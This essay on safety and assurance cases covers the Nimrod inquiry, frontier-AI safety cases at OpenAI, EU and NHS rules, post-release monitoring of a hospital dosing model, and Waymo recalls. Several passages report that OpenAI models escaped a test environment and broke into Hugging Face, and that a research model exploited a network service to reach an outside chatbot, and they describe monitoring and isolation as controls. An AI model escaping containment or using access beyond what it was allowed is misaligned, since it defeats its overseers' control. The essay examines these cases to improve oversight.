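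Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as a document to finish. They did not start again even after a direct warning, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004.

He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name might not have helped much, because a team convinced its aircraft is safe can fill in a risk case just as carelessly. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already thought.

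### Safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that governments support outside reviewers, encourage developers to write and share safety cases for these models, and consider using the cases to check compliance with future regulation. Two years later, researchers still disagree about how much of the older engineering method will work for them.

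Lee and colleagues think it is insufficient on its own. An aircraft's designers write its specification before they build it, whereas a model's developers discover many of its abilities after training. There may also be no agreed right answer to test against, so developers often argue that a model is no worse than whatever people use now. Lee and colleagues observe that many of those baselines never received formal certification, which makes this a weak argument for safety even when the comparison is accurate.

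Their remedy is a library of reusable argument patterns, including ones for comparison with a baseline, for frequent updates, and for decisions that depend on a risk threshold. They illustrate it with an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. They also propose that developers build each case with software that imports new test results, that a government body or accredited third party validate the case, and that a registry keep every approved version. This would make cases much easier to keep current. It could also make paper safety easier to produce, since users can see from a template which boxes to fill.

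Feakins and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint. They argue that the older methods still apply, but that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without most of the practice behind it. Engineers develop a safety case from the start of design until the system's retirement. The frontier AI literature has mostly treated it as a document written after training to justify release on the grounds that tests have not found dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe to use because of many decisions made during their design, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety.

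They also object to limiting the hazards to catastrophes. One influential framework counts a harm only if it involves thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Under that definition, a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only if the losses are large enough, even though the underlying fault is the same. Advocates recommend safety cases because they have worked in other industries, but that reason no longer holds if developers leave out the methods used there.

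The criticism of timing is convincing, but Feakins and colleagues' own example shows how hard an assurance case is to write. Its top goal is that a frontier model does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that are two hazards: deceptive behaviour by the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each has controls during development, deployment and later use. The example is only an illustration, and it would fail the logic check above, because a model could avoid both hazards and still cause a catastrophe in another way. Specialists can list most of the ways a dose of a blood thinner can hurt someone, but no comparable list exists for a general-purpose model.

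Other critics doubt the whole idea of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development. Nimrod supports both sides, because the people who wrote its safety case did reason badly, but Haddon-Cave wanted to improve safety cases rather than abolish them.

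#### What OpenAI has adopted

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 28 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It does not promise the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because, it says, complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI describes the difficulty fairly, but the same difficulty is a reason to be more cautious about starting the next run.

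Because these guidelines apply during training, they partly answer the complaint that AI developers justify safety only at release. They also include a search for defeaters. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone other than the case's author must look for holes in it, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run, and auditors must have enough access to check the argument. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause all the affected runs.

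OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes two safety reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The company says it cannot yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone during research, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring at that stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

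That report contains the sort of evidence a reviewer would want. On September 20 a research model exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. The company can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this removes only part of the doubt, because most of the delay in September came before any such order took effect. More relevantly, the system now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. A reviewer would still want to know how often it fails to detect this.

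#### Who is free to disagree

A dissent report is useful only if its author can write it without fear and somebody acts on it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned senior executives months before the July incident, and that the executives told them testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI now says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

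Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, raise a related worry in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety-case programme. They write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts as they used to. Accounts of the dismissals differ, and the letter gives one side. But even a mistaken belief that dissent is dangerous would weaken the safety case, because people would stop reporting doubts.

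Outside assessors can help with this. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 16, 2026) describes a pilot in which the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot's rules cover conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This access is a large improvement on reading a finished report. QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows that nominal independence is not enough, so it matters whether these assessors can publish an unwelcome finding and whether such a finding can stop a release.

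### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. It must also test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds it chose in advance. The Act itself doesn't set a failure rate or explicitly require an assurance case, but a good case would contain much of what the Act requires.

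These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for regulated products, but during 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. If the invented hospital were in the EU, its supplier would still have to comply with existing medical device law, which requires risk management, clinical evidence and, for most software that guides treatment, a review by an outside body.

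Separate rules cover frontier models. The EU's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk began in August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a single risk process for both laws. The process covers models the company has released. It also covers some models used only internally, but only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Neither law requires a full safety case. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States and backed four California bills, including SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

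Unlike the AI Act, the National Health Service (NHS) in England requires safety cases for health software. Standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the software. Each party must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report and appoint a qualified clinician to take responsibility for the work. DCB0160 matters because a product that is safe in one hospital can be dangerous in another.

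In practice, many organisations don't meet these requirements. A national study of compliance found that only 25.6% of the digital health technologies deployed in the NHS were fully assured. The rest are not necessarily dangerous, but a hospital buying a dosing system should ask to see both safety cases before it signs the contract, even if the product is already in use elsewhere.

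## Keeping the claim true after release

The evidence in an assurance case comes from one version of a system during one period of use. The invented hospital relies on 196,000 test cases without a harmful dose, but these are evidence only of how the tested version performs for patients like those in the test. If the supplier retrains the model or the mix of patients changes, the case may no longer support its claim.

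### Reusing evidence when the model changes

Statistically, a retrained model is a new system, so the old version's cases without failures count as evidence for the new version only if an argument connects the two.

The most direct option is to repeat the test, which takes much less work if the hospital has kept the old cases and the specialists' verdicts. The hospital runs the new version on all 196,000 cases, and the old verdict still applies wherever the dose is unchanged. If 2% of the doses differ, three specialists each review about 3,900 cases. At five minutes per case, that takes 980 hours in total, compared with 49,000 hours for a complete review.

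This works only if the stored cases still resemble the hospital's patients and the supplier hasn't used them to build the new version. Testing many versions also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass. The hospital accepted a 2% chance that a version just over the limit would pass this test. If the supplier delivered eight such versions over two years and the hospital tested each on fresh cases, there would be a 15% chance that at least one passed.

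The evidence for the guard may also no longer apply. Specialists based the guard's 90 test doses on the old model's mistakes, and the new model may make different mistakes that the guard is worse at stopping.

A second option is to prove that the change can't affect the claim. The proof that no dose exceeds 15 milligrams covers the code that limits the dose, so it holds for any model whose output passes through that code. If the supplier only moves the model to a faster computer, a verifier might be able to prove that the model gives the same dose on both computers for every permitted input. Without a proof, it is risky to assume that the claim still holds because the supplier didn't touch the relevant part, since a change in one component can alter how another behaves.

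The hospital can also release the new version in stages, for example by running it silently beside the old one for a month, then using it on one ward, then everywhere. In that first month, the new version would make about 16,700 proposals. If specialists judged them all, they would almost certainly catch a version that proposed a harmful dose in one case in 1,000, and they would have an 81% chance of catching one that did so in one case in 10,000. Staged release limits the damage from a serious fault, but it can't replace the test, because the specialists would have only a 28% chance of catching a version at twice the hospital's limit.

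### Agreeing changes in advance for medical devices

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can agree with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on a plan for future changes. Congress authorised these "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI software in December 2024.

The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market the device. The plan describes each intended change and how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and distribute updates, and it assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure and the device keeps its intended use.

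A plan for the invented dosing system might allow retraining every three months on new records, with the same inputs and drug. The supplier could release a new version only if it passed the 196,000-case test, and would otherwise keep the old one. Extending the system to a different drug would fall outside the plan.

The regulator approves the procedure but does not examine the new versions, so safety depends heavily on the acceptance test. If the plan required only that a version propose no harmful dose in 1,000 test cases, a version that proposed one in every 1,000 cases on average would still pass 37% of the time.

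### Choosing what to monitor

Counting harmful doses takes too long to show that a system has become more dangerous. At its limit, the dosing system proposes two harmful doses a year. An alarm triggered by five in a year would go off by chance about once in nineteen years, but would take 2.7 years on average to detect a doubling of the rate.

The hospital therefore needs leading indicators, which are measurements that tend to change before many patients come to harm. It can find them by going through the assumptions in its assurance case:

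| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratories report in the expected units | Each laboratory's median kidney result, daily | 20% away from the past month's median | The duty pharmacist doses that laboratory's patients by hand |
| The patients resemble those in the test | Share with severe kidney disease who take the antibiotic, weekly | 0.8% | The chief pharmacist has the system pass these patients on |
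| The system's doses keep clotting results within the tested range | Share of results outside the range, weekly | 1%, twice the rate in the pilot | The chief pharmacist has staff check every dose on the affected wards |
| The model performs as it did in the test | Corrections among 700 reviewed proposals, weekly | 18 | The chief pharmacist has staff check every proposal until someone explains the rise |

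The hospital must also name who can stop the system. Any duty pharmacist should be able to switch it off immediately, without asking permission. Only the chief pharmacist should be able to switch it back on, after recording the reason. Dai and colleagues would not expand a system's autonomy until such arrangements are in place.

#### A threshold for pharmacists' corrections

The threshold of 18 comes from a short calculation. Suppose pharmacists review 100 randomly chosen proposals a day and normally correct 1.3% of them, the estimate for model B. They then make an average of 9.1 corrections a week, and 18.2 if the rate doubles. The average delay before an alarm is

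1 / (chance of an alarm in one week)

With a threshold of 18, a doubled rate has a 55% chance of triggering the alarm each week, so the average delay is about 1.8 weeks. Other thresholds give:

| Corrections that trigger an alarm | Time between false alarms | Average delay after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| 18 | 3.2 years | 1.8 weeks |
| 22 | 95 years | 4.7 weeks |

The middle row seems the best compromise, because staff soon learn to ignore an alarm that gives a false warning every three months. But the system makes about 7,000 proposals during the average delay, and there is a 9% chance that nobody will have noticed the doubling after three weeks. If pharmacists reviewed all 550 daily proposals, the hospital could use a daily threshold of 17 and would notice after about four days.

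A fall in corrections may also be a bad sign, because it could mean that the pharmacists have started to trust the system too much. If they began correcting half as many doses as before, a second alarm set at two or fewer corrections a week would alert the hospital after about six weeks on average. Adding this alarm would roughly double the number of false alarms.

This indicator's main weakness is that most corrections are minor, so a new fault that proposes a lethal dose to one patient in 50,000 would hardly change the total. The hospital should therefore investigate every serious correction individually, without waiting for the total to reach a threshold. These corrections are near misses, which Bloomfield and Rushby suggest detecting in systems that are too important to fail, so that people can act before the situation becomes critical.

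### What drift detectors miss

A drift detector is a program that compares recent inputs with earlier ones and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set amount. It is good at catching large changes, such as when a laboratory switches the units of a common kidney test and the numbers change by a factor of about 88.

Many detectors check each input separately, so they can miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients have severe kidney disease, 10% take the antibiotic, and 0.5% are in both groups. If the overlap grows to 2% while the two totals stay the same, a detector that checks only the totals won't detect the change. In the earlier invented figures, that change raised the rate of harmful doses from 0.6 to 2.1 in 100,000.

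A detector that monitors only inputs can't detect a change in the right answers. If new research shows that frail patients need lower doses, the patients and their test results will look the same as before, but the system will be wrong more often. Detectors can also be too sensitive. With thousands of patients a month, a statistical test can flag a change of a few months in their average age, which probably doesn't matter.

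Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, warn that a model's performance can decline without any obvious failure while its processor and memory use look normal. They reviewed 44 studies of tools for running AI systems responsibly. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic use. The tools rarely connected warning signals to the people accountable for acting on them, so a hospital that buys a drift detector still has to decide who will respond to its warnings.

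#### When outcomes arrive months later

Checking the system against patient outcomes would avoid some of these problems, but the results can come too late. Too low a dose of a blood thinner may lead to a clot months later, and a different hospital may treat it. If the original hospital learns of such clots after six months, the system will have made another 100,000 proposals by then. A supplier that updates the model every three months will also have replaced it twice, so the results will be for a version no longer in use.

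Recent months will also look safer than they were, because most of their clots haven't been found yet. The hospital can use earlier signs instead, such as the next day's clotting test, and have specialists judge a random sample of doses each month. It should still compare these signs with the eventual outcomes, since a patient with a good test result can still develop a clot.

### Waymo and the school buses

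Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but the company has still recalled its software several times. Its December 2025 recall shows how a change to one part of a system can cause a failure in another. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars already had features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

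Miles driven with earlier releases couldn't have revealed this fault. The claim that the new release didn't change the bus features would have been true, but it would have led to the wrong conclusion.

Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on September 22, before the police had issued any citations for the fault. Engineers identified the cause in October, a safety committee approved an urgent fix on October 30, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by November 17. The monitoring worked, but the full repair took 56 days, during which Waymo received 12 citations. A response chosen in advance, such as avoiding schools at certain hours, could have reduced the risk in the meantime. Austin's school district later asked for something similar, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

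Waymo said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the Austin district reported five more incidents in November after the company announced the changes. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)).

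This doesn't prove that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and up to a year has passed since the update, so incidents may have become less frequent even if most came after it. Waymo says it has had no such citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Judging the fix requires comparing the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the update.

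None of the events in the original recall caused a collision, so they did not affect Waymo's crash statistics. The claim that its cars crash less than human drivers could be true even though the cars did not always wait for school buses.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes on freeways. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving each time it met to review these events. The company then recalled the software, began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

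The failures recurred between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents, and three more followed on November 9 (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another that appeared to try to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

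Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls, which Waymo filed on November 19. One covers closed freeway lanes, and the other covers junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily obstructed, and Waymo had finished the update for it on November 6. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers. As of November 30 the closed-lane recall had no final fix, and Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

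Narrowing the operational domain is often the quickest way to make a claim true again. Waymo did this in an earlier flood-related recall by tightening its weather restrictions while it worked on a remedy, according to a letter from NHTSA.

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Construction closures are also a small part of driving, so a system can handle them badly and still have an excellent overall record. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the eleven closed-lane incidents in its latest recall. But even if those incidents were independent, that result would be consistent with a collision risk of up to about 24% per incident, at 95% confidence.

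A better claim would have included a separate limit for closures, with wrong entries as the leading indicator, and a standard for returning to the freeway. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter at most one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a wrong entry. It could collect many of these with a specialist behind the wheel. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. Because the June update was also meant to be a corrective action, the regulator should ask for numerical evidence this time.
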